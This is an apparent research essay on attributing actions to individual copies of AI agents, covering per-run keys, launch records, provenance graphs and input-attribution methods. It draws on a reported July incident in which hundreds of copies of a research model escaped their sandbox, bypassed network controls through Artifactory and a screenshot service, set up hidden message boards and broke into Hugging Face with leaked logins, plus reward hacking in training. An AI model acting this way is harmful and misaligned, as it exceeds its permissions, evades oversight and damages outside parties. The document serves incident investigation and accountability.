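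A chain may also be the wrong structure for recording delegation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), divides authority among the user, the organization that deploys the agent, a coordinating agent, its sub-agents and the tools they call. It notes that delegation among agents can branch and merge. Nested "act" fields can represent only one line of delegation, so if a sub-agent combines requests from two coordinating agents into one calendar change, a single token will leave out one of those two agents.

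### Signed records of each action

A token can show who made a request, but someone with access to the log can still alter or delete the entry that describes it. A signed action record also protects that entry. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes a single signed record of the agent, its owner, the request, the action and the decision that authorized it. Each record also includes a hash of the agent's previous record. If someone edits a record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record, and if someone deletes it, the next record refers to one that is missing.

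These links would also help a responder find the rest of the damage. Starting from the deleted table, the responder could follow the hashes back through the agent's earlier actions, and find what the agent did next by searching for records that link to the deletion. In the July intrusion, investigators had to assemble such sequences from transcripts, with estimated times.

How well the proposal handles parallel copies depends on what counts as an agent. Hood derives an agent's identifier from a founding document and keeps it fixed for the agent's operational lifetime. If a company launches 200 runs from one document, they all share an identifier. Two runs acting at the same moment could also link to the same previous record, which would fork the chain. A separate document for each run would avoid both problems. Hood also makes the task identifier optional, so a valid record of the deletion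 might not include the task that led to it.

### Who asks for separate identities

The companion report to the Singapore Consensus makes "traceable identity" one of its ten principles for managing agents. Bengio and colleagues define it as the use of "unique, verifiable identifiers for agentic systems", along with credentials with limited scope and lifetime that an agent cannot pass on. They want these to help outsiders check whom they are dealing with, help operators intervene when something goes wrong, and make it possible to attribute actions "to the relevant agent or deployment".

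The last two words of that phrase weaken the demand considerably, because all 200 runs in the example belong to one deployment, and the company could attribute the deletion to that deployment without knowing which run did it. The report does acknowledge that operators can create, clone and destroy agents too quickly for long-lasting credentials to be practical, and that such agents need temporary ones. It also describes national standards under development in China that would cover identifiers for both an agent package and an instance, the distinction an investigator needs.

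NIST is more direct in its August 2026 blog post, calling for agents to be "first-class entities with their own unique identifiers". It wants operators to tie each agent's credentials to the user or system operating it, and to give short-lived agents equally short-lived credentials. A blog post has less force than a standard, and NIST's larger project is still at an early stage. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys and how to achieve *non-repudiation*, meaning that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it later. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a November 2026 talk by Galluzzo (2026).

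NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments in November, although the center had released a summary of earlier ones. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.) According to the concept paper, the project will initially focus on agents inside an organization and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. That would help a company in OpenAI's position more than one in Hugging Face's.

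The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has already published token exchange, DPoP and HTTP Message Signatures. Other work is less advanced:

- Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) extends workload identity across different systems. It has its own IETF working group, and NIST described it in August as an emerging standard.
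- The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant builds on existing login standards. NIST also described it as emerging.
- Transaction Tokens would carry the details of an authorization along a chain of people and agents, so that each step can pass on narrower permissions. NIST described this as work in progress.
- Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT) held a "birds of a feather" session at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, as Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports. Such sessions help participants decide whether a topic deserves a working group.
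- Hood's identifier chain is an independent submission intended to be informational, so it is not on course to become an IETF standard. The May 2026 version had an expiry date of November 27.

### How many organizations have them

Measurements of how many organizations give each run its own credential are hard to find. The closest figures come from a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which sells tools for building and testing APIs, the interfaces through which programs use one another's services. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys* reports that a quarter of the responding organizations had agents calling their APIs in production. About three in ten let agents use the same credentials as other API clients, and about four in ten had not worked out how to handle identity and credentials for agents.

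These questions concern telling agents apart from other software, which is easier than telling two copies of an agent apart. An organization could give its agents one credential, separate from those of other software, and count as having solved the problem even if 200 runs shared that credential. The proportion of organizations that could not use credentials to identify a run is therefore probably well above three in ten.

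Independent sources also suggest that good practice is uncommon, though they give no percentages. NIST says it has quickly become common for people to share their personal or work credentials with agents. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 primary sources and found few documented deployments that could reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let the person contest it afterward.

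### The cost of managing the keys

The obvious objection is that separate keys create a lot of work. A company that starts 200 runs a day would need 200 new keys a day, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs in the evaluation behind the July intrusion. Someone has to run the system that issues credentials, and if it fails, new runs may not be able to start. Every service the agents use must also be able to check the proof and log the result.

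Signing takes little computation, since one processor core can produce thousands of signatures a second. Much of the other work comes from long-lived credentials, which somebody has to store, renew and remember to cancel. A key that exists only for one run needs much less of this. Artis, who proposed a security design called Ephemeral Agent Credentialing, argues that organizations building agent systems now can match credentials to short-lived agents from the start, instead of adapting an identity model made for other kinds of software. The argument is convincing for new systems, where the software that launches a run already has to set up its container and could generate a key at the same time.

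If the organization that owns the agents keeps all their private keys in a central store, it can find and revoke a key quickly in an emergency. But the store is an attractive target, because an intruder who steals its contents can sign as any run. Alternatively, each run can generate its own private key and have the central system certify only the public half. An intruder who broke into the central system could still issue new credentials under false names, but could not sign with the keys that existing runs hold.

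Older systems are harder to change, because many accept only a username and password. One solution is to create a temporary database username for each run and delete it when the run ends, which some password-management software can already do. The database log then identifies the run without any change to the database. Another is to put a gateway in front of the old system. The gateway checks each run's key, records it, and then logs in with the shared password, which the agents never receive. This can be much cheaper than replacing the old system, but if an agent finds another route to the database, the gateway won't record what it does there.

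## The case for provenance first: launch records and task binding

Even if every run has its own key, a responder who knows which key was used for a request must still look it up in a record of launches to learn which run held it. The case for provenance first begins with that record, which can distinguish runs even if they have no separate keys. Two hundred copies of an agent may share an image and a password, but the record shows when each one started, on which machine, and for which task.

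Launch and task records also help with the repair, because a key can show that run 86 deleted the table but not whether somebody told it to. Much of the information already exists, since a scheduler has to track where it placed each run in order to manage it.

The July intrusion suggests that a run's task can be a good guide to its behavior. OpenAI found afterward that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. Copies of the same model behaved very differently depending on their assigned task, so a list of each run's task would have helped responders choose which runs to examine first.

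Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, go further and call provenance "the only viable basis for making responsibility computable and actionable". They define a party's causal contribution to a harm as a difference between two probabilities:

κ = Pr[harm | what happened] − Pr[harm | the same events without that party's decisions]

They apply this to people and companies, but it also works for runs. If the table would have survived without run 86, that run's κ is close to 1 and the other 199 runs have values close to 0. Estimating κ requires a record of what each run did, and it remains an estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. "Only" seems too strong for the narrower problem of telling copies apart, which separate keys can also solve, but a key is clearly not enough to assign responsibility.

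### Recording the launch

The program that starts a run can write the run's launch record before the agent acts, and store the record where the agent cannot reach it.

| Field | What a responder can match it with |
|---|---|
| Launcher (the person or service that ordered the run) | Job lists and approvals |
| Parent process | The machine's log of which program started which |
| Host machine and network address | Addresses in database and firewall logs |
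| Container | The machine's log of which container opened each connection |
| Start and end time, and why the run ended | The time of the damage |
| Software and model version | Known faults in a particular version |
| Configuration | The tools and permissions the action required |

Suppose the database log shows that the delete command arrived at 14:03:07 from address 10.0.4.17, port 48312, where the port number distinguishes this connection from others on the same machine. The machine's connection log shows that container c7f2 had that port open at the time. The launch records show that run 86 occupied container c7f2 from 13:58 to 14:11. The responder has traced the command to the run in two lookups, without a separate key or a transcript.

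The model name an operator requests may not always refer to the same underlying model, so the auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) stores both the name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports. It also starts each run in its own process with a new workspace and hides its logging code from the agent.

The reason a run ended is easy to leave out, but an investigator may need it. METR could not tell why many of the July agents stopped early on July 12, including a large fraction of two batches that had started at different times.

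### Where the trail breaks

Both lookups work only if an address, port or container name refers to the same thing in two different logs, and several ordinary situations break that condition.

Operating systems reuse process numbers after a process ends, and containers usually number their processes separately, so all 200 containers may have a process 1. Identifying a process therefore requires its number, its machine or container, and its start time. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that follows processes and files from inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One version stores its data by process number and has to delete old entries so that a new process doesn't inherit an old one's history. The other attaches the data to the kernel's own record of the process, which disappears when the process does.

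Systems also reuse network addresses. A busy cluster may give a stopped container's address to a new container within seconds, so a three-second difference between two machines' clocks can lead a responder to the wrong run. If both machines logged the same event, such as the opening of one connection, the responder can measure the difference and correct for it.

A shared proxy hides the original address. If all 200 runs reach the database through one proxy, the database log contains only the proxy's address, and the responder needs the proxy's log to find the original address. When the July agents reached the internet through Artifactory, outsiders saw requests from that server rather than from the container that made them.

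Some containers last only a few seconds. A monitoring tool that lists the running containers every 30 seconds misses about two-thirds of those that last ten seconds, and any log stored inside a container may disappear with it. It is safer for the launcher to send a record elsewhere every time a container starts or stops.

An agent's actions can also take effect after its run ends. Suppose run 86 schedules a job for 15:03 that will delete the table, and the run finishes at 14:11. At 15:03, the operating system's scheduling service starts the process that deletes the table. A search for runs active at that time, or for processes those runs started, will miss run 86.

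*AgentSight* (2025) proposed monitoring from the kernel both an agent's messages to its model and its operations on the machine. It connects the two partly by timing and by which process started which, and Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentLoupe* that it therefore cannot trace a delayed job. Their system labels each exchange with the model and copies that label to any process the agent starts, any file the agent writes, and any process that later opens the file. In one test, an agent wrote a script and scheduled it to run hourly. When the script later opened a network connection, AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the exchange that had produced the script.

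This kind of monitoring adds little running time. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5%, 7.7% and 8.0%, and Cui and colleagues measured slowdowns of 0.2–3.5% for Agent-Warden. Accuracy is less certain. Bao and colleagues tested two cases and have not measured how often their labels are missing or wrong. Agent-Warden deliberately records too many links. For example, when a child process ends, it links the parent to whatever influenced the child. When many copies of an agent share files, excess links could make harmless runs look connected to the damage.

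### Sending the identifier with each request

The scheduler can create an identifier for each run at launch and store it with the number of the ticket that describes the task. If every request included this identifier, responders could trace a database log entry to its run, and then to the task, without matching addresses and times.

Many companies already have software that could carry the identifier. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for *tracing*, which follows a request as it passes between services. Each request carries a header called "traceparent", which contains a 32-character identifier for the whole trace and a 16-character identifier for the current step, or *span*. Each service keeps the trace identifier, substitutes its own span identifier and passes the header on. Because each service also records which span came before its own, an investigator can later reconstruct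 the sequence.

However, a trace identifier does not reliably identify a run. One run may start hundreds of traces during a long task, and five runs that split a task may all belong to one trace. An operator can put the run's identifier in a second header, called "baggage", but each service has to copy it into its own log.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that delegate to each other. Its suggested log entry includes identifiers for the workflow, the task, the current span and the span that requested it, along with the calling agent, the receiving agent and the outcome. The entry has no separate field for the running copy. If every copy of the receiving agent uses the same agent identifier, a responder has to use the span identifier to tell them apart.

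Surapani and colleagues treat the tool call as the point where a system should bring identity, permission and provenance together. It is also a sensible place to add the run identifier for attribution, because that is when a model's output becomes an action on another system.

### Who writes the identifier

An agent that can run commands can usually write its own request headers. If run 86 labels a request with run 87's identifier, by mistake or on purpose, the database will log the wrong run.

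A gateway between the agent and the service can prevent this. The launcher gives each container a private connection to the gateway and records which run identifier belongs to that connection. When a request arrives, the gateway removes any run identifier the agent included and adds the recorded one. The agent never handles the identifier that is logged, so the agent can't change it. If each run has its own key, the gateway could also use the keys to recognize runs.

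The gateway has to be well out of the agents' reach. On July 9, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox, and could probably have tampered with a gateway on that machine. OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked one of these agents when it tried to reach the internet directly, so the agent evidently didn't control them. It then reached the internet through Artifactory, so an operator also has to close any route that bypasses the gateway.

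### When a service drops the identifier

The identifier also has to reach the log of the system that acts. Suppose the agents send requests to an orders service, which sends its own commands to the database. If the orders service doesn't pass the identifier on, the database log shows only the orders service's account. The responder then has to match the database log to the orders service's log by time. This is easy if the service was handling one request at 14:03:07, but if it was handling requests from six runs, any of the six could be responsible.

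Identifiers can also get lost when a service delays or batches requests. A service that queues requests has to save each identifier with its request, since the run may have finished by the time the service processes the request. A service that combines requests from several runs into one database command has to list every run's identifier.

To save money, many companies also keep only a sample of their traces. If a company keeps a random 1%, there is a 99% chance that it discarded the trace of a deletion it needs to investigate. Run identifiers for consequential actions should therefore be recorded in an audit log that keeps every entry, even if tracing software delivered them.

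### From 200 runs to one

In the deleted-table example, suppose all 200 runs reach the database through a shared proxy that logs connections but not commands. The address in the database log then can't distinguish between runs, but the proxy's log shows that only 31 had a connection open at 14:03. The company's records show that eight of those 31 were working on a ticket to migrate old orders to a new table. A gateway in front of the proxy also added a run identifier to each command as a comment, and the database logged that comment with the deletion.

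| Evidence | Runs left | Bits of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| Connection open at 14:03 | 31 | 2.7 |
| Assigned to the migration ticket | 8 | 2.0 |
| Run identifier added by the gateway | 1 | 3.0 |

If the responder starts with the identifier, the identifier removes all 7.6 bits of uncertainty, but the other records are still a useful check. If it points to run 86 but run 86 had no connection open at 14:03, one of the records is wrong.

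Without the identifier, eight candidate runs remain, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. They share a ticket and an image, and their start times may differ by less than a second if the scheduler launched them as a batch. Other launch fields may not help either, because the proxy hides which machine the command came from. But the responder now has only eight transcripts to search for the delete command.

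Eight candidates may also be few enough to pause together. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. A company with a similar tool could stop every run on the migration ticket at once.

The ticket is weaker evidence than the connection times, because a run can delete a table unrelated to its task but cannot send a command through the proxy without a connection. Attacking Hugging Face was not part of the July agents' task, so a responder who had looked only for runs with a reason to contact the company might have excluded all 700. The 23 runs that were connected but not on the ticket are less likely to have deleted the table, but the responder should keep their transcripts until the evidence rules them out.

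### How complete the records are

Nian and colleagues propose ways to measure whether a log is good enough for an investigation. The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. *Record fidelity* is the share of the required fields that investigators can recover for each recorded action. *Attribution completeness* is the share of actions with a full chain of responsibility.

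A log can score high on the first two measures and still lack information needed for attribution. Suppose agents take 1,000 relevant actions in a day and the log contains 990 of them, with nine of the ten required fields in each entry. Its action coverage rate is 99% and its record fidelity is 90%. But if the missing field is always the run identifier, the log alone can't attribute any of those actions to a run. Similarly, Nian and colleagues prove that omitting a single required field can make a compliance rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains.

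Their paper also reports results for Aegis, a gateway from the same research group that checks each tool call before it runs. Aegis logs the tool, its full arguments, its output, the time and the decision to allow or block the call. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so the delay would be hard to notice. Aegis also records the immediate executor and its session, which could distinguish copies if each run had its own session, but it doesn't record the full chain of delegation that led to the call.

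*SARC* is designed to preserve that chain. Each entry lists every agent between the original requester and the action, and a coordinating agent must attach its workers' full records as branches of a tree. In 50 simulations of a purchasing agent, each with 1,000 orders, an automated checker found no structural faults in SARC's records. But the checker only required each chain of responsibility to be non-empty, so a log that named the wrong agent every time could have passed. The simulation's 21-millisecond delay per step was assumed, not measured.

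The audit trail that Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian proposed in 2026 has strong protection against tampering, but Nian and colleagues point out that it covers stages in a model's life, such as fine-tuning and deployment, and not individual tool calls. PROV-AGENT, a 2025 system that Case summarizes, is closer to what a responder needs because it extends a general web standard for provenance to cover agents' prompts, responses, decisions and interactions.

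Researchers have found it easier to measure whether records are complete than whether they are correct. *AgentTrails* (2026), which uses ordinary logs to reconstruct which of an agent's steps depended on which, acknowledges that no benchmarks with known correct answers exist for this kind of provenance. An operator could test its own records by starting 200 copies of an agent, instructing one to delete a test table, and checking whether responders who haven't been told which copy it was can identify it from the records.

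### Storage, privacy and other organizations' records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. Keeping everything could be expensive, but launch and task records are small, and an operator that can't afford to keep every transcript can still keep every launch record. At two kilobytes each, 200 launch records take up 400 kilobytes, and adding a 32-character identifier to a million log entries takes about 32 megabytes. Transcripts are much larger. METR's were often many millions of tokens long, and at about four characters per token, a five-million-token transcript takes up 20 megabytes.

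Transcripts also contain most of the private information. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive content, limiting how long operators keep it, or storing summaries. Nian and colleagues make similar suggestions but acknowledge they have not established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit. A company could delete transcripts after a month and keep launch records for a year, with those records listing each ticket's number instead of its text. The launch records would still name the people who ordered the runs, so an employer could use the records to monitor its staff.

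Launch records are much less useful to a victim outside the company, such as Hugging Face, because the victim doesn't have them. An operator's gateway could help by adding a random run identifier to every outgoing request. Outsiders would learn nothing from the identifier, but if they logged it, the operator could later use it to look up the run.

Even this would fail if an agent sent its requests through somebody else's system. The July agents relayed requests through another company's container and public web services. One run built a web address that contained a small page of code, had a public screenshot service open it, and read the results from the image. The destination would have received a request from the screenshot service, without any identifier that OpenAI's gateway had added. Investigators would then need the relay's records too, and Nian and colleagues list combining partial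 records from several organizations as an open problem.

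## Input lineage: tracing what led an instance to act

A run identifier can show that run 86 deleted a table, but not what prompted the deletion. Run 86 may have opened a document that called the table obsolete, or read a message in which another agent asked for the deletion. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for an agent that uses its own access to carry out a stranger's instruction.

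Responders therefore need to find out which run executed the action, which input led the run to take it, and who supplied that input. If the company stops run 86 but leaves the document in place, the next run to open the document may delete another table. If the company removes the document without finding its author, the author can post it again.

### Drawing the graph

A *provenance graph* is a map of what read and wrote what. Its nodes are processes, files and messages, and each edge records a read or a write and the time it happened. Suppose the logs contain five events:

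| Time | Event | Relation in PROV |
|---|---|---|
| 13:40 | Run 12 reads a supplier's web page | Run 12 *used* the page |
| 13:44 | Run 12 writes a notes file | The notes *wasGeneratedBy* run 12 |
| 13:59 | Run 86 reads the notes | Run 86 *used* the notes |
| 14:01 | Run 51 edits the notes | The new version *wasGeneratedBy* run 51 |
| 14:03 | Run 86 sends the delete command | The command *wasGeneratedBy* run 86 |

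To search backward, a responder starts at the delete command and finds the process that sent it, run 86. The responder then lists everything run 86 had read before 14:03, which here is only the notes file, and checks which runs had written to the file before run 86 opened it at 13:59. Only run 12 had, because run 51 made its edit two minutes after that. Run 12 had read the supplier's page, and the search ends there because the company has no logs of who edits the supplier's website.

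This gives a candidate answer to each question. Run 86 executed the deletion, the notes may have prompted it, and the supplier may have written the instruction. But an edge shows only that a run read something, so the responder still has to check whether the page and the notes mentioned deleting a table.

The right-hand column uses PROV, a vocabulary for such graphs that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. In PROV, an *entity* is a thing such as a file or a message, and an *activity* is something that happens over time, such as a run. An *agent* is a person, company or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity. The software in run 86 and the company that launched the run can both be agents, and the relation *actedOnBehalfOf* can link the software to the company. PROV can also treat each version of a file as a separate entity, which distinguishes run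 51's edit from the text that run 86 read.

PROV-AGENT, the 2025 extension for AI agents, adds types for prompts, model calls, responses and tool calls. With these, a responder could trace the delete command to the tool call that issued it, then to the model call that produced it, and then to the exact prompt. But late in a long run, that prompt may contain nearly everything the agent has read.

### Fifty documents and one deletion

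Suppose run 86 reads 50 documents and then deletes the table. The backward search returns all 50, which leaves 5.6 bits of uncertainty about which one led to the deletion. If a different run wrote each of those documents after reading 50 others, searching one more step back could return 2,500 documents.

A provenance graph links everything a process writes to everything it has read so far, so the dependencies multiply in any process that runs for a long time, such as a mail server. Security researchers call this *dependence explosion*. METR describes how one of the July agents, PHASEONE10841, which started the main message board, compressed its notes into a file for a successor with the same task and a larger budget. In a provenance graph, anything PHASEONE10841 had read before writing those notes could have influenced anything the successor did after reading them.

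One remedy is to split a long execution into units and give each unit its own node. BEEP, which researchers at Purdue University published in 2013, treats each pass through a program's main loop as a unit, because many long-running programs handle one request or event per pass. If run 86 works through its documents in ten batches of five and clears its context between batches, a deletion in the last batch can depend only on the last five documents. That removes 3.3 bits of uncertainty about which document led to the deletion and leaves 2.3.

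The gain disappears if the agent carries a summary from batch to batch, because the summary depends on every earlier document and so puts all 50 back in the lineage. Many agents summarize their work when their context fills up. Files the agent saved during earlier batches can have the same effect.

Another remedy is to label data and copy the label wherever the data goes. AgentLoupe's labels, for example, follow an agent's output into files and processes. Suppose 50 documents are labeled D1 to D50, and an ordinary program extracts a table name from D48 and puts it into the delete command. The name keeps the label D48, so the responder needs to examine only one document instead of 50.

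However, the label shows only where the name came from, and the reason for the deletion may be in another document. D48 could be a harmless inventory of tables, while D46 contains the instruction "delete every table listed in the inventory". A responder who followed the label would correct the inventory and leave the instruction in place.

### Why a model's context is harder to trace

When an ordinary program copies a table name, a monitor can follow the copy from one memory location to the next. It can't do this inside a language model, which computes each word of its output from its whole context. A monitor that must not miss any influence therefore has to put all 50 labels on everything the model writes. Splitting the run into model calls can't solve this dependence explosion, because it happens within a single call.

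Searching for matching text helps only when the model repeats what it read. The model can also paraphrase a document, translate it, or act on something that two documents imply only when read together. A context also doesn't reliably separate instructions from data, so a model may follow as an instruction a sentence that most programs would only store or display.

An operator can avoid part of the problem by not putting all 50 documents into one context. In CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts values from untrusted text, and the software that carries out the plan tracks where each value came from. This makes the agent less flexible, because it plans before reading anything and can't easily change the plan in response to what it reads.

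Some influences on a run aren't in its context. OpenAI reports that it trained the research model during the period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. This may be why July's agents were so quick to look for a board, but a graph of what a July run read would not include the model's training.

A run's earlier output can influence its later actions without the agent knowing it. METR found an agent that lost part of its memory in a container reset and later reasoned about seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending. Here the graph would be more informative than the agent's own account, because the board kept the messages.

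### Estimating which input mattered

Even when data can't be traced through the model, an investigator can estimate afterward which earlier items influenced an action. One method, *leave-one-out*, removes each item from the recorded history in turn and uses a model to measure how much less probable the recorded action becomes. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) removes many different combinations of items and estimates each item's effect from the results.

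Both methods rank items by their influence on the action as a whole, but parts of an action can have different origins, like the table name and the reason for deleting it. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with the investigator's question. In the paper's example, a customer-service agent cancels a flight reservation. The source is a rule in the agent's instructions if the investigator asks which policy allowed the cancellation, but it is the customer's request if the investigator asks where the reservation number came from.

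Their method doesn't need access to the model that acted. It gives a small downloadable model the recorded history, the real action, and an alternative action that leaves out the detail in question, such as the reservation number. It measures how strongly the small model prefers the real action, and then calculates how sensitive that preference is to each *token* (a word or part of a word) in the history. Tokens related to the question get extra weight:

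token score = sensitivity × e^(relevance/τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly relevance affects the scores. To score a whole message or tool result, the method sums its token scores and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long items don't score higher just because they are long.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a new benchmark of 1,396 questions about simulated agents, some of them doing customer service and others facing malicious instructions hidden in their data. The questions ask about the policy behind an action, the origin of a detail, how a failure spread, or what led to unsafe behavior. The main test used 1,041 questions about actions by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The table gives the share of questions for which each method ranked the correct source first:

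| Small model used | Liu and colleagues' method | Leave-one-out | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 37.8% | 45.2% | 42.4% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 57.3% | 32.5% | 37.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 53.5% | 34.3% | 36.9% |

The new method did much better with two of the small models and worse with the third. It also takes less computation, needing two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with about 41 forward passes for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite. But the comparison favors it, since the two older methods were not designed to use the question.

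Combining the three small models worked better. If they agreed on the source, the system accepted it. Otherwise, another language model chose from their top candidates. This found the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best large model that Liu and colleagues prompted directly. GPT-4.1 scored 57.1% on its own actions, so asking a model to explain what it did is not reliable. The full system took 7.4 seconds per question, about 30% less than the fastest large model.

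With 1,041 questions, each of these accuracy figures could be off by about three percentage points, so the lead over Claude is fairly small. The large models tested were also not the strongest available. Liu and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.6 to help write the benchmark's answers but left it out of the comparison.

Another test measured whether the question affected the ranking. It kept the action the same in 40 histories but replaced the question with one about a different kind of source. A score of 1 means the method always ranked the right source first, and 0.5 means it always ranked it second. The score for the original source fell from 0.671 to 0.355, while the source that matched the new question scored 0.695. The ranking therefore depended on the question, not just on which sources looked important.

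Who&When, a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, is a harder test of attribution among agents. The task is to name the agent and the step responsible for each failure. On the algorithm-generated cases, Liu and colleagues' method found the exact step 23.8% of the time, which beat three earlier methods, but random guessing scores 19.1%. On the hand-crafted cases, it scored 15.5%, against 4.2% for guessing. Results like these could help a responder decide which records to read first, but they would be a poor basis for assigning responsibility.

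### Removing an input and running again

These scores measure agreement with labels that GPT-5.6 proposed and people checked. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the cases they both examined, so the labels probably match what a careful reader would call the source. That source may not have caused the model's action, and Liu and colleagues say that their method does not establish causes inside the acting model. In some of their tests, a different small model ranked sources better than the model that had acted. This may mean that the benchmark rewards finding what looks like the source to a reader more than finding what caused the action.

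In these leave-one-out tests, small models rescored an action that had already happened, with the item removed. A more direct test is to rerun the original agent without the item. Hu and colleagues list this kind of replay among the ways to approximate κ, their measure of causal contribution. The same method works for a document: subtract how often the agent takes the action without the document from how often it does so with it. Suppose the company restores run 86's starting conditions with a test table. The agent deletes the table in 18 of 20 reruns with D46 in place, and in one of 20 after the company replaces D46 with harmless text. The estimate of κ for D46 is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

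Several reruns are necessary because an agent may act differently each time. Testing all 50 documents this way takes 1,000 reruns, plus 20 with nothing removed, but the test can still miss a cause that appears twice. If D46 and D12 both contain an instruction to delete the table, removing only one changes little, so both have a κ near zero. Testing every pair would take 24,500 reruns, so it makes more sense to choose a few suspects with a ranking method that takes little compute and rerun only those.

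A high κ for a document also doesn't determine how much blame its author deserves. Hu and colleagues require that a reasonably informed person in the author's position should have foreseen the harm. An employee who wrote "we no longer use this table" for colleagues might not meet that condition, while someone who hid a delete command in a web page would.

METR could not rerun the model behind most of the July attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Instead, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the most important messages that agents wrote and read in each stretch of transcript, and rate from 1 to 5 how much each message changed what its reader did. Matching the written messages with the read ones identified both the writers and the readers of many messages. The ratings are Sol's judgments, and METR found Sol often unreliable at this kind of analysis.

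OpenAI accidentally ran one removal test when its switch to a fresh copy of Artifactory wiped the old message board. Agents soon built another, so the old messages were evidently not necessary for the behavior, at least in a model that had trained while such a board existed. On July 20, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as message boards. Clearing an agent's inputs in this way is a sensible emergency measure, but it may not fix the cause.

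### From a leaked login to a command on Hugging Face's servers

Several runs contributed to gaining access to Hugging Face. METR believes it started with PHASEONE10841, which found a restricted Hugging Face dataset at about 08:00 UTC on July 9 and asked the board whether anyone had a login. A day later, 38148c posted exposed credentials it had found, two by METR's count and 14 by OpenAI's. In its reasoning, 38148c mentions needing to report to "MARB", so METR thinks another agent, MARB051, probably gave the order.

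Early on July 11, an agent called 38148c uploaded a dataset that exposed a Hugging Face server's files. Another agent, CURRENT, reproduced the method and posted its version. MARB051 then dropped its earlier project, posted an alert, and set up a place on the board for work on Hugging Face. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon, JAN183411 ran a command on a Hugging Face server.

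| Run | What its own record shows | What the other records add |
|---|---|---|
| 38148c | It found and posted logins, then made a server disclose files | Other agents had asked for the logins, and many used what it posted |
| CURRENT | It read about a method, repeated it and posted the result | Hundreds of agents joined the attack after its post |
| JAN183411 | It ran a command on a Hugging Face server | Other agents had obtained logins and internal data hours earlier |

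A responder with only JAN183411's record might conclude that one run broke into Hugging Face. With only 38148c's record, they would know how the first data got out but not what other agents did with the method. CURRENT's record is the easiest to misread. METR places the rush of agents after CURRENT's post, so the post may have influenced more runs than the original it copied, but the record on its own looks like a minor copy.

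The link from these earlier steps to JAN183411 is the weakest. The fact that JAN183411 came later doesn't by itself show that it relied on them. According to OpenAI, the first command used a different flaw from the one that had disclosed the files. Another agent may also have contributed, because OpenAI says that "an agent" had already confirmed, without running a command, that the flaw it used could be used to run commands. OpenAI doesn't identify that agent.

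JAN183411 mentions in its reasoning that another agent had searched an earlier model's records and found nothing, so it evidently knew about some of the other agents' work. METR does not list the posts JAN183411 had read. Until someone traces those reads, a provenance graph can include an edge from 38148c's post to CURRENT, but an edge from either to JAN183411 would be a guess.

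## The case against naming a single instance

Even if investigators traced every post that JAN183411 read before it ran a command on Hugging Face's server, they might not find one run to hold responsible. About 700 runs took part in the attack, nearly all of them copies of one model, and they shared logins, tools and instructions.

"Which instance?" may be the wrong question for two reasons. If the fault lies in the model, its training or its deployment, any copy in the same position might have done the same, so identifying the copy that acted explains little. And if several runs divided the work, the act belongs to all of them, so a report that names only one is inaccurate.

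### A fault that every copy shares

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share any habits the model learned in training. OpenAI looked for such habits in the training of the research model behind most of the July attack. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing its code. It broke into the environment that held the library, copied the code into its answer and earned a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. Over part of one training run, agents increasingly probed infrastructure outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents improperly sharing data, rose sharply.

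The agents' behavior also depended on deployment conditions that were not specific to one copy. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the system prompt and software used in OpenAI's products. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, and tasks that no model had solved were about 47 times as likely as other tasks to come up there.

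Agents also invented some things more than once. According to METR, PHASEONE10841 started the main message board without knowing that other agents had set up a less popular one about five hours earlier. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, also about five hours apart. If PHASEONE10841 had never run, the agents would probably still have found a way to communicate.

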